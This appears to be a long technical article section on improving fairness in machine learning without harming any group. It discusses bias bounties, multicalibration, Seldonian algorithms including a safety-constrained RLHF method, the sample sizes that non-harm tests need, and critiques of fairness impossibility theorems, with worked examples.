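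In this invented example, 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one question. Some are older users, and some write in a particular dialect. The middle columns show the number of wrong answers.

| Model | Older, dialect (100 people) | Older, other (200) | Younger, dialect (300) | Younger, other (400) | Error rate, older | Error rate, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
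| Update for older users | 10 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Update for dialect speakers | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Repair for older users | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 16.7% | 10.0% |

The second update helps dialect speakers as a whole, so the organiser accepts it. But the updated model works badly for older dialect speakers, and the error rate for older users almost doubles.

After every update, the scheme therefore compares the current model with all earlier versions on each group accepted so far. If an earlier version was clearly better for a group, the scheme adds a new first entry to the list, sending the group's members back to that version. In the example, older users return to the version from the first update. The entry only has to point to an earlier place in the list, so Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list. If a repair harms another accepted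 group, the scheme repairs that group too. Each repair also lowers the overall loss, so the process must end.

### Which groups the theorem protects

The monotonicity theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted group g satisfies

L(g, current model) ≤ L(g, best earlier model) + ε/μ

The earlier models include the baseline, so this is an approximate version of non-harm. The error term is larger for smaller groups. With ε = 0.02, it is 6.7 percentage points for the older users, who are 30 percent of the population, and 100 points for a group that makes up 2 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the smaller group.

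Reducing ε takes a great deal of data. If people make up to U submissions, the theorem requires

n ≥ 65 ln(2(U + 8/ε³)/δ) / ε³

held-out examples. For ε = 0.02, 1,000 submissions and 95 percent confidence, that is about 140 million. The number is so high because submitters learn something about the held-out data each time the organiser accepts or rejects a pair, and the proof covers every way they might exploit this. It grows only slowly with the number of submissions. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding noise to the checks could reduce it by a factor of √(1/ε), which is about seven here.

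The scheme does not protect groups that nobody has submitted. Suppose 20 of the younger dialect speakers are nurses who ask about drug doses. The second update could raise the number of wrong answers they get from 2 to 8 and still pass, because it removes 60 errors among younger dialect speakers overall. The scheme also does not require any gap to shrink, since people may submit improvements for the best-served group.

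### Trials on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the scheme on four prediction tasks with US census data, such as whether a person has a job. They started from a deliberately simple model and submitted 11 groups defined by race, gender or age, each with a decision tree trained on that group alone. Once the scheme accepted a group and its tree, the group's error on the held-out data never rose. However, the researchers used the same data to accept the updates and to measure the errors, which weakens this evidence. The held-out sets had between about 4,400 and 39,000 people, far fewer than the theorem requires.

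The trials also showed that updates can raise the error for groups not yet on the list. In the Oregon income prediction task, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose significantly when the model accepted updates for young and middle-aged people.

The order of submission also matters. The researchers ran the New York employment task twice, with the groups in different orders. The final overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points. Both runs may avoid harming any group relative to the baseline, yet one leaves Black people much better off than the other.

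In a classroom trial, one of the most successful teams got 15 updates accepted and lowered the overall error from 28.0 to 16.7 percent. About 97 percent of the improvement came from the first two updates, which gave men and women separate models. In the last accepted group, the error rate fell from 56 to 32 percent, which is consistent with a drop from 14 errors to 8 among 25 people. The trial had no safeguard against overfitting to the held-out data, so such a small improvement could easily be due to chance.

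*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in which about 45 student teams improved a model that predicts income. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, and the program accepted 20. One team automated its search and submitted 3,137 pairs, which delayed checks on the other teams' submissions.

The final shared model was only about 0.01 percent more accurate on test data than the best single team's model. But the trial gave good evidence that repairs are necessary. Each later accepted update that covered the whole population triggered repairs, because it improved the overall result while making some earlier group worse off. When the researchers simulated the trial again with a lower acceptance threshold, the model overfitted, and with a higher one it performed worse.

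Both trials used tables in which race, gender and age are columns. The students could search those columns for badly served groups, which would not work on raw images or text.

### Multicalibration

Bias bounties use an idea from multicalibration, which corrects predicted probabilities for many overlapping groups. A predictor is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs in that group. For example, among members given a 30 percent chance of repaying a loan, about 30 percent repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires this for every group in a large collection, up to an error of α. The collection might contain every group defined by a short combination of attributes.

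Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Look for a group and a predicted value v for which the true rate differs from v by more than the permitted error.
2. Shift the prediction for those people towards the true rate.
3. Stop when no such group and value remain.

If the true rate is v + d, a full correction lowers these people's average squared error by d². Fairness and overall accuracy therefore improve together, but *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the predictor also becomes more complex.

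A single correction can still harm people within the group. Suppose a predictor gives 100 women a 30 percent chance of repaying, and 50 of them repay. Raising the prediction to 50 percent lowers their average squared error by 0.04. But if 40 of the women are older and only 30 percent of those repay, the correction raises the older women's error by 0.04. The algorithm fixes this only if older women are one of the groups in its collection.

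Under a slightly stronger condition, multicalibration gives non-harm for each group. Let h be the old prediction, x the new one and y the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Within a group,

E[(y − h)²] = E[(y − x)²] + E[(x − h)²] + 2E[(y − x)(x − h)]

The last term is zero if the new predictions are right on average both among group members with the same new prediction and among those with the same old prediction. The group's squared error then falls by E[(x − h)²], the average squared size of the change. A developer can arrange this by dividing each group into sets of members who share an old prediction and adding those sets to the collection.

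With real data, the equality is only approximate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. If the set contains only the baseline, this approximately guarantees that the population as a whole is not harmed. But even at α = 0.01, the error can rise by almost 0.06, which is large given that always guessing 50 percent yields a squared error of only 0.25. Halving α multiplies the number of examples their learning theorem requires by about 45.

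Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20 percent chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but on dry days the first city's forecast chance of rain was much higher than the second's. Without better information about individual days, the only way to remove this gap is to make the forecasts less accurate.

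Researchers now use multicalibration with language models, mainly to correct confidence scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts estimates of whether an answer is reliable so that they are right on average for each group of prompts, such as medical questions. Users can use these estimates to judge how far to trust an answer, but the answers themselves do not improve for the groups that get the worst ones.

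### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that return a model only if it passes a statistical test. They called them Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

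Pr(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part, which played no role in training, to compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

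A developer can define g from ordinary statistics such as each gender's false negative rate. The developer could then enter the double requirement directly, with one constraint for each group, L(a, new) − L(a, base) ≤ 0, and another for the gap. If the algorithm finds no solution, the developer keeps the baseline.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent probability. This requirement limits only the gap, so a model could also meet it by making predictions worse for one group instead of better for the other. In a related test with five definitions of fairness, the researchers found no significant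 loss of overall accuracy.

Their experiment on insulin doses is closer to a test of non-harm, because it compared each new policy with the existing one. The algorithm looked for a better way to calculate doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes, and had to show that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made it more common, and it could improve on the existing policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this.

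### Training language models from human feedback

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to this process. They trained a second model, the cost model, to score how harmful an answer is. Their method, HC-RLHF, returns a chatbot only if an upper bound on its average cost is below a chosen threshold. The bound comes from Student's t-test:

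upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test prompts and t a number set by the confidence level. During training, the method uses a deliberately pessimistic version of this bound, so that the candidate is more likely to pass.

In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned an unsafe chatbot. The permitted failure rate was 10 percent, and 30 successes barely support that limit, since they rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how the method behaves when it should return no solution.

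A second experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, used five increasingly strict thresholds, with only one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while an existing method without a test missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, so the test did not make the chatbot less helpful on average.

The guarantee covers the average cost over all prompts, and its threshold is a fixed number unrelated to any baseline. Suppose one group writes 5 percent of the prompts. If its average cost rises by 2 and everyone else's falls by 0.2, the overall average falls by 0.09, so the new chatbot passes more easily than the old one. To certify that no group is harmed, a developer would have to test the difference between the new and old costs separately for each group.

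### How many test examples non-harm takes

Suppose a developer tests the old and new models on the same people. For each person, the change in loss is 1 if only the new model is wrong, −1 if only the old one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such numbers is likely to fall below its true value, whatever their distribution. If the observed average change is zero, ruling out a true loss of more than t with confidence 1 − δ takes

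n = 2 ln(1/δ) / t²

For a loss of two percentage points and 95 percent confidence, this is 2 × 3.0 / 0.0004, or about 15,000 people from one group.

*Bias in Bios* has 56 cells, one for each gender in each profession. For all 56 bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/56. The number of examples needed then rises to about 35,000 per cell. The total is nearly two million, about five times the size of the whole dataset.

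Better tests need far fewer people. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that the models disagree about everybody, but debiasing often changes few predictions. If the models disagree about at most 5 percent of people, the variance of the changes is at most v = 0.05, and Bernstein's inequality gives

n = 2 ln(1/δ) (v + t/3) / t²

Student's t-test, which is close to a normal approximation for large samples, needs fewer still.

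| Test | One group | Each of 56 cells, bounds hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Bernstein, 5% disagreement | 850 | 2,000 |
| Normal approximation, 5% disagreement | 340 | 1,200 |

The last row is the least reliable. Among 340 people, the models would disagree about only 17, and the approximation can be poor with so few disagreements. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such approximations. The Bernstein figures assume that the developer knows the disagreement rate, and estimating it from the same data raises them somewhat.

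The correction for 56 cells is also unnecessary if the developer releases the model only when every cell passes. A model that harms some cell by more than two points would have to pass that cell's test to be released, and this happens at most 5 percent of the time. So the first column of the table applies to every cell.

However, these calculations assume that the observed change is exactly zero. If the two models are equally accurate, the new one will look slightly worse in about half of the cells and will almost certainly fail at least one test. For an 80 percent chance of passing all 56 tests, each cell needs about 2,300 people, by the normal approximation. *Bias in Bios* has fewer than 2,300 rappers, even with both genders combined.

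Passing the test also shows only that no cell loses more than two points. Ruling out any loss requires the new model to do better than the old one in the sample. The numbers in the table are enough if the observed gain is two points.

Small samples can support only weak guarantees. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses exact bounds for yes-or-no outcomes to check rules for when a language model should decline to answer. For the model Gemma 2 2B, one of the two checks used 22 questions and allowed a failure rate of up to 50 percent. A rule with six failures passed because the upper bound on its failure rate was 47 percent, while a rule with seven did not pass because its bound was 52 percent.

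### Obstacles in open-ended generation

Like separate models, a bias bounty depends on knowing which group each input belongs to. A submitter could define the group as all messages that a program classifies as a certain dialect, but the guarantee would then cover those messages and not the dialect's speakers. Suppose the program selects 1,000 messages, 200 of them by mistake. If the new model makes 100 fewer errors on the 800 correctly selected messages and 40 more on the other 200, the update passes even though the people who wrote those 200 are worse off.

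The tests also need a loss that people agree on, but people may disagree about which of two answers to a request for advice is better. Developers often ask another language model to judge. According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from their own model family. If a judge overrates the new model's answers for one group, a test can certify an improvement that the group doesn't experience.

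That paper uses multicalibration to correct judges and reports better calibration and better predictions of human preferences on five benchmarks. It also proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong by up to 50 percentage points, on average, about a group that the correction method can't detect from the text. Supplying the group label removes this source of error, but again requires knowing each user's group.

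Measures of bias have a similar weakness. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier evaluations don't distinguish answers that mention a possible bias from answers that show one. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, can check whether answers stay similar when only the gender or race in a prompt changes. Two equally bad answers would pass this check, so passing doesn't show that no group is harmed.

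Even with a perfect judge, nobody can compute a model's exact rate of harmful answers, because there are too many possible answers to check. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of possible outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Developers must instead estimate the rate from a sample, which has to be large if the harm is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to a group, a developer needs about 30,000 answers without a single case.

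Finally, the tests assume that future users resemble those in the test data. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption for their own guarantee and warn that prompts may change after release. A group's average gain can then become a loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new chatbot is five points more accurate than the old one on a group's short questions and five points less accurate on its long ones. If 70 percent of the questions are short, the group gains two points on average. If people later learn to write longer questions and only 30 percent are short, the group does two points worse than it would with the old chatbot.

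## When a gap can shrink without harm to any group

Debiasing has helped both groups in some tests, harmed both in others, and often helped one at the other's expense. Much of this variation arises because models differ greatly in how many avoidable errors they make about each group before debiasing. A method can improve a model for a group only if the model was making such errors about that group.

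### The best possible model is best for every identifiable group

A Bayes-optimal model, f*, gives each input the prediction with the lowest expected loss over all people who share that input. It is an ideal, because computing it would require complete knowledge of the population.

Suppose that a group is identifiable, meaning that the input always reveals whether a person belongs to it. Under any model h, the group's average loss is the sum, over the inputs x that belong to the group, of

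Pr(x | group a) · E[loss of the prediction h(x) | x]

The model affects only the second factor, and f* minimizes that factor for every x. So L(a, f*) ≤ L(a, h) for every identifiable group a and every model h.

Conversely, if a model is not Bayes-optimal, another model predicts better for some group of inputs. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this group, together with the better model, a "certificate of sub-optimality". Participants in their bias bounties submit these certificates.

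The argument fails when the input doesn't reveal the group. For example, the best prediction from the text "that's sick" alone is more accurate for group A than for group B.

### Room for the worse-off group

A gap between two identifiable groups can shrink without harm to either exactly when the baseline makes avoidable errors about the worse-off group. Suppose group B is worse off than group A under the baseline. If the baseline is optimal for B, B's loss can't fall, so the gap can shrink only if A's loss rises, which is levelling down. If the baseline is not optimal for B, a developer could use f* for B and keep the baseline for A. This would lower B's loss without raising A's. If it put B too far ahead, the developer could use f* for only some of B's inputs.

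These invented error rates, in percent, show why a Pareto improvement may still widen the gap:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Best possible for both groups | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Best possible for B, baseline for A | 10 | 16 | 6 |

The best possible model helps both groups, but it helps A more. Larger vision-language models did the same in two of the four families that Tan and colleagues tested. The last row meets advanced satisfaction, but only because the developer withholds an available improvement from A.

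No method can guarantee that it will narrow the gap on every task without harming a group, because on some tasks any model that narrows the gap harms at least one. This limit is broader than Zhao and Gordon's bound, which applies only when both groups must receive "yes" at similar rates. A method can still offer a conditional guarantee. With a Seldonian algorithm, for example, the developer keeps the baseline unless a new model passes tests for the gap and for harm to each group.

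All of this concerns one loss at a time. A classifier with the lowest possible error rate may still be able to improve its true positive rate for surgeons by labeling more people as surgeons, but it would also mislabel more people who aren't surgeons.

The same reasoning helps explain the mixed record of concept erasure. Any prediction made from an edited vector could also be made from the original, because a model could apply the edit first. Erasure therefore can't lower the best achievable loss for any group that the original vectors identify. It can help such a group only if the original classifier was making avoidable errors about it.

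### When both groups must lose

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out which pairs of group errors a developer can achieve with a given set of inputs. If the inputs reveal the group, these pairs fill a rectangle, because the developer can choose each group's predictions separately. At one corner, both groups have their lowest possible error. From there, the gap can shrink only if the better-off group's error rises.

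Closing the gap can do more harm when the groups share inputs. Suppose the best possible model makes no errors on clear messages and gets about 30 percent of ambiguous ones wrong, regardless of who wrote them. Ambiguous messages make up 10 percent of group A's messages and 50 percent of group B's, so the error rates are 3 and 15 percent. Nothing in the input identifies the author's group, so the model can narrow the gap only by making errors on clear messages. This raises A's error rate more because a larger share of A's messages are clear. The gap closes when the model also gets 30 percent of clear messages wrong. Both groups then have an error rate of 30 percent, twice B's original rate.

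Some people would accept such an outcome. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 percent of participants chose divisions of payoffs that were more equal but worse for everyone.

They also prove that narrowing the gap can require raising both groups' errors only if the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that one group does at least as well as the other even under the model that is best for the other group. Inputs can be skewed simply because they are more informative about one group, for example when hospitals keep better records for richer patients. If each group does better than the other under its own best model, any proposal that narrows the gap by harming both groups has a better alternative. New inputs can therefore remove the need for this kind of levelling down.

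### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that unequal performance can arise from the task itself, from learning with limited data, and from the limits of a class of models. The paper has a theorem for each source, but all three prove less than its text suggests.

The theorem about tasks considers a group b that makes up a share p of the population. Let m be the lowest loss that any model can achieve for this group, and assume that m is above zero. For a model h, let ε be everyone else's loss divided by group b's loss, so that ε = 1 means parity. Then the overall loss is at least

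ε · m if ε ≤ 1, and ε · m · (1 − p) if ε > 1

To prove this, write the overall loss as p · L(b, h) + (1 − p) · ε · L(b, h). If ε is at most 1, this sum is at least ε · L(b, h), and L(b, h) is at least m. If ε is above 1, dropping the first term gives the result.

Suppose group b is 20 percent of the population, no model can have an error rate below 20 percent for it, and a model could be error-free for everyone else. The best overall error rate is then 0.2 × 20, or 4 percent. If the two error rates must be equal, the overall rate is at least 20 percent, because the model must also be wrong about at least 20 percent of everyone else, with no benefit to group b.

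The theorem is correct, and its result for this example also follows from the Bayes-optimality argument. But the paper concludes that "improving outcomes for one group without affecting another is impossible" when some groups are harder to predict than others. That does not follow, as three possible models for the same task show (error rates in percent):

| Model | Group b | Everyone else | Overall | Theorem's minimum overall |
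|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed baseline | 30 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Improved for group b | 20 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Moving from the first row to the second helps group b, harms nobody and narrows the gap from 25 points to 15. Both rows satisfy the theorem, which limits how low the overall loss can be at a given ratio but does not limit improvements on a flawed baseline.

Equality and overall performance don't conflict when the groups are equally hard to predict. If the lowest possible error rate is 20 percent for both groups, the best model already has equal error rates. Than's further claim that any task with irreducible uncertainty forces a choice between equality and overall performance is therefore wrong.

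The theorem about model classes has the same formula and proof, but m is now the lowest loss for group b within a given class of models. The same objections apply, but this version usefully implies that a developer may be able to lower m by choosing a more flexible class.

The theorem about learning concerns tasks for which a perfect model exists, but the learning method sees only n examples. It defines the ratio as everyone else's error rate divided by either group b's error rate or a constant c, whichever is larger. The constant, which is at most 1, keeps the ratio from exploding when group b's error rate is tiny. The theorem states that for every learning method there is a task on which this ratio averages at least 1/4. The proof constructs such a task:

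1. Give everyone in group b the same label. Divide everyone else into at least 2n equally common types, and choose each type's label by flipping a coin.
2. The n examples reveal the labels of at most n types, so at least half of the types remain unseen.
3. On an unseen type, any model is wrong half the time on average. The error rate for everyone else therefore averages at least 1/4.
4. The ratio divides this error rate by a number no greater than 1, so it also averages at least 1/4.

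A lower bound of 1/4 on the ratio cannot show disparity, because the ratio at parity is 1, which is above the bound. For example, a method that ignores the data and flips a coin for every person satisfies the theorem with no disparity, since its error rate is 50 percent for both groups and its ratio is exactly 1 for any c up to 1/2.

The proof does show that a method can't learn from clean data about types of people who are missing from that data. The paper attributes the result to small groups being rare in samples, but in the proof, the people who are hard to learn about are everyone outside group b, and they could be 90 percent of the population.

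The paper claims that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This claim relies on a corollary that a given method's overall loss on its worst task is at least c(1 − p)/4. But c is only part of the definition of the ratio and doesn't constrain the learning method. The bound holds for every permitted c, including c = 1, where it is strongest, and it applies equally to methods that ignore fairness. The corollary therefore gives no reason to think that fairness makes learning slower.

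### When a fairness rule harms the group it protects

A fairness rule can make the worse-off group even worse off if it is based on the wrong measure. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, give the example of a bank that earns 1 on every repaid loan and loses 2 on every default, so it lends to people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. There are two groups, each made up of three equally common types of people, whose chances of repaying are 75, 75 and 25 percent in group A and 100, 0 and 0 percent in group B. A regulator then requires equality of opportunity, which means that people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

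| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a loan, before the rule | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Receive a loan, after the rule | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Receive a loan among those who would repay, before | 85.7% | 100% |
| Receive a loan among those who would repay, after | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The bank's cheapest way to comply is to refuse loans to one in seven creditworthy people in group B. Group B already received fewer loans and now receives even fewer, while group A gains nothing.

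The harm occurs because the regulator's measure picks out the wrong group as worse off. It counts a loan as a benefit only for people who would repay it, so group A appears worse off, but group B actually is if everyone values a loan equally, as the example assumes. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that when the same group is worse off by both the regulator's measure and people's actual benefits, the rule never lowers that group's welfare. A regulator can sometimes check this condition without knowing the benefits exactly. If the assumed benefits are within a factor of 1.2 of the true ones for everybody, the same group must be worse off by both measures whenever the groups' assumed welfare differs by a factor of more than 1.44.

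When the two measures are identical, the rule usually helps the worse-off group at the better-off group's expense, which meets base but not advanced satisfaction. The bank's profit from each group falls as that group's welfare moves away from the level the bank would choose freely, so the most profitable common level lies between the two original levels. The proof also assumes that the bank knows everyone's exact chance of repaying. Classifiers have only estimates, which may be one reason equality of opportunity harmed worse-off groups in Zhu and colleagues' test.

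### Testing whether a better model exists

Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal model, so a developer needs another way to tell whether the baseline can be improved. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical test in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. Its null hypothesis is that no permitted model is more accurate for both groups and also has a smaller gap. Like a Seldonian algorithm, the test uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to check it. The candidate passes only if its higher accuracy for group A, higher accuracy for group B and smaller gap are all statistically significant. The analyst repeats this with several random splits of the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the median p-value is below half the chosen significance level.

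Repeating the test on multiple splits protects against cheating. With a single split, an analyst could secretly rerun the test until they got a lucky result, but getting lucky in half of the splits at once is much harder.

The researchers applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care management programme. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients, and the algorithm enrolled the 3 percent with the highest risk scores. Accuracy for each group was measured as the average number of chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, so a higher number meant the programme was reaching sicker people. In one split of the data, a new model raised this number from 6.33 to 7.44 for Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for white patients, which reduced the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. The median p-value over seven splits was 0.0001.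 Further tests supported the claim that the gap could shrink by up to 64 percent with no loss of accuracy for either group.

The hospital's algorithm had so much room to improve because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their illnesses. A model that predicts one quantity well can be far from optimal for predicting another.

The result is weaker as evidence that no group was harmed, because the measure covers only enrolled patients. The programme has a fixed number of places, so whenever the new model selects a different patient, someone else loses a place. If the new model enrolled fewer but sicker white patients, the measure would show an improvement for white patients.

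The test can also show that a better model exists, but it doesn't certify a particular one. To get a replacement, Auerbach and colleagues recommend that a developer apply the search method again to all the data. This leaves no data for testing the new model, so a developer who wants a guarantee should set some aside first. A failed test is inconclusive because a better search might have found an improvement.

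### Searching among equally accurate models

Many models can have nearly the same overall accuracy and still make different errors. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) search such models for a fairer replacement for a baseline model. Their method finds the model with the smallest disparity among those whose overall loss stays below a limit, such as 1 percent above the baseline's.

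They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They searched among simple models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defendants | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
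|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger disparity than any of the similarly accurate models, so its accuracy did not require a disparity that large. But none of those models eliminated the disparity among people who did not reoffend.

The limit on overall loss, like McNamara and colleagues' bound on average risk, can allow a large loss to a small group. A developer who wants to avoid harming any group would need a separate limit for each group, set at that group's baseline loss.

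Differences among equally accurate models are evidence that they can be improved on. Suppose two models have the same overall loss, but one is better for group A and the other for group B. If a developer can identify the groups, using the better model for each gives a lower overall loss than using either model alone.

Coston and colleagues also show how missing outcomes can hide a gap. A bank only learns whether applicants would repay a loan if it lends to them. In a partly simulated test based on 7,414 loan applications in Australia, measuring only the funded applicants made the disparities between disadvantaged and other regions look smaller than they were.

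### New data and new inputs

A Bayes-optimal model is optimal only for the inputs it receives. If a hospital adds a test that predicts illness well in an underserved group, the lowest achievable loss for that group falls, so a model that couldn't be improved for the group now can be. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest using bias bounties to find such cases. If many people try to improve a model for a group and the model's error on that group stays high, the developer probably needs better data about the group. But a bounty can't show whether the people in the data are typical of their group, because it tests every proposal on the same kind of data.

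Labelling data is expensive, so it helps to choose examples that are likely to reduce both the loss and the gap. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in another paper titled *Fairness Without Harm*, which is unrelated to the one by Ustun, Liu and Parkes. Their method needs group labels only for a small validation set. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model guesses a label for every example in a large unlabelled pool.
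2. For each example, the method estimates how one training step on it would change the accuracy loss and a measure of the gap on the validation set.
3. Among the examples that should reduce both, it selects those with the largest expected effect on the gap and asks people for their true labels.
4. It repeats the estimate with the true labels, drops examples that no longer qualify, and trains on the rest.
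5. It rejects the new model if overall validation accuracy has fallen too far below its starting value.

The estimate in step 2 compares gradients, which show how a loss changes when the model's weights change slightly. If η is the size of the training step, the expected change in the gap measure is approximately

−η · (gradient of the loss on the new example) · (gradient of the gap measure on the validation set)

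If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the gap measure should fall.

The method generally achieved smaller gaps than other ways of choosing examples, at similar accuracy, on income data, COMPAS and photographs of celebrities. Another method, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, sometimes reduced the gap on the photographs to almost zero, but its accuracy was then only about 50 percent on a yes-or-no task.

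The "harm" in the paper's title is a loss of overall accuracy, so the method could accept a model that is worse for a small group. The theorems don't rule this out, because they put upper limits on the new model's loss and on the difference between one group's loss and the average, but don't compare any group with its baseline. Since the validation set already contains group labels, a developer could replace the check in step 5 with one for each group, although a small validation set would miss small drops in a group's accuracy.

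More data from one group doesn't necessarily help every group. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study two groups that must share one linear model. A developer chooses how much weight to give each group's error, but can only estimate the best model for those weights from a sample. They prove that the estimated model can have a higher error for one group and a lower error for the other than the developer intended, even if the weighted total barely changes.

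The best way to divide a data budget depends on whether the developer knows the distribution of inputs in each group. A developer who does, for example from a lender's records of all its applicants, should collect more outcomes from groups with more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied inputs. If the developer doesn't know the distribution and the groups differ greatly in how inputs relate to outcomes, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of examples from each group, even if one group has much more weight.
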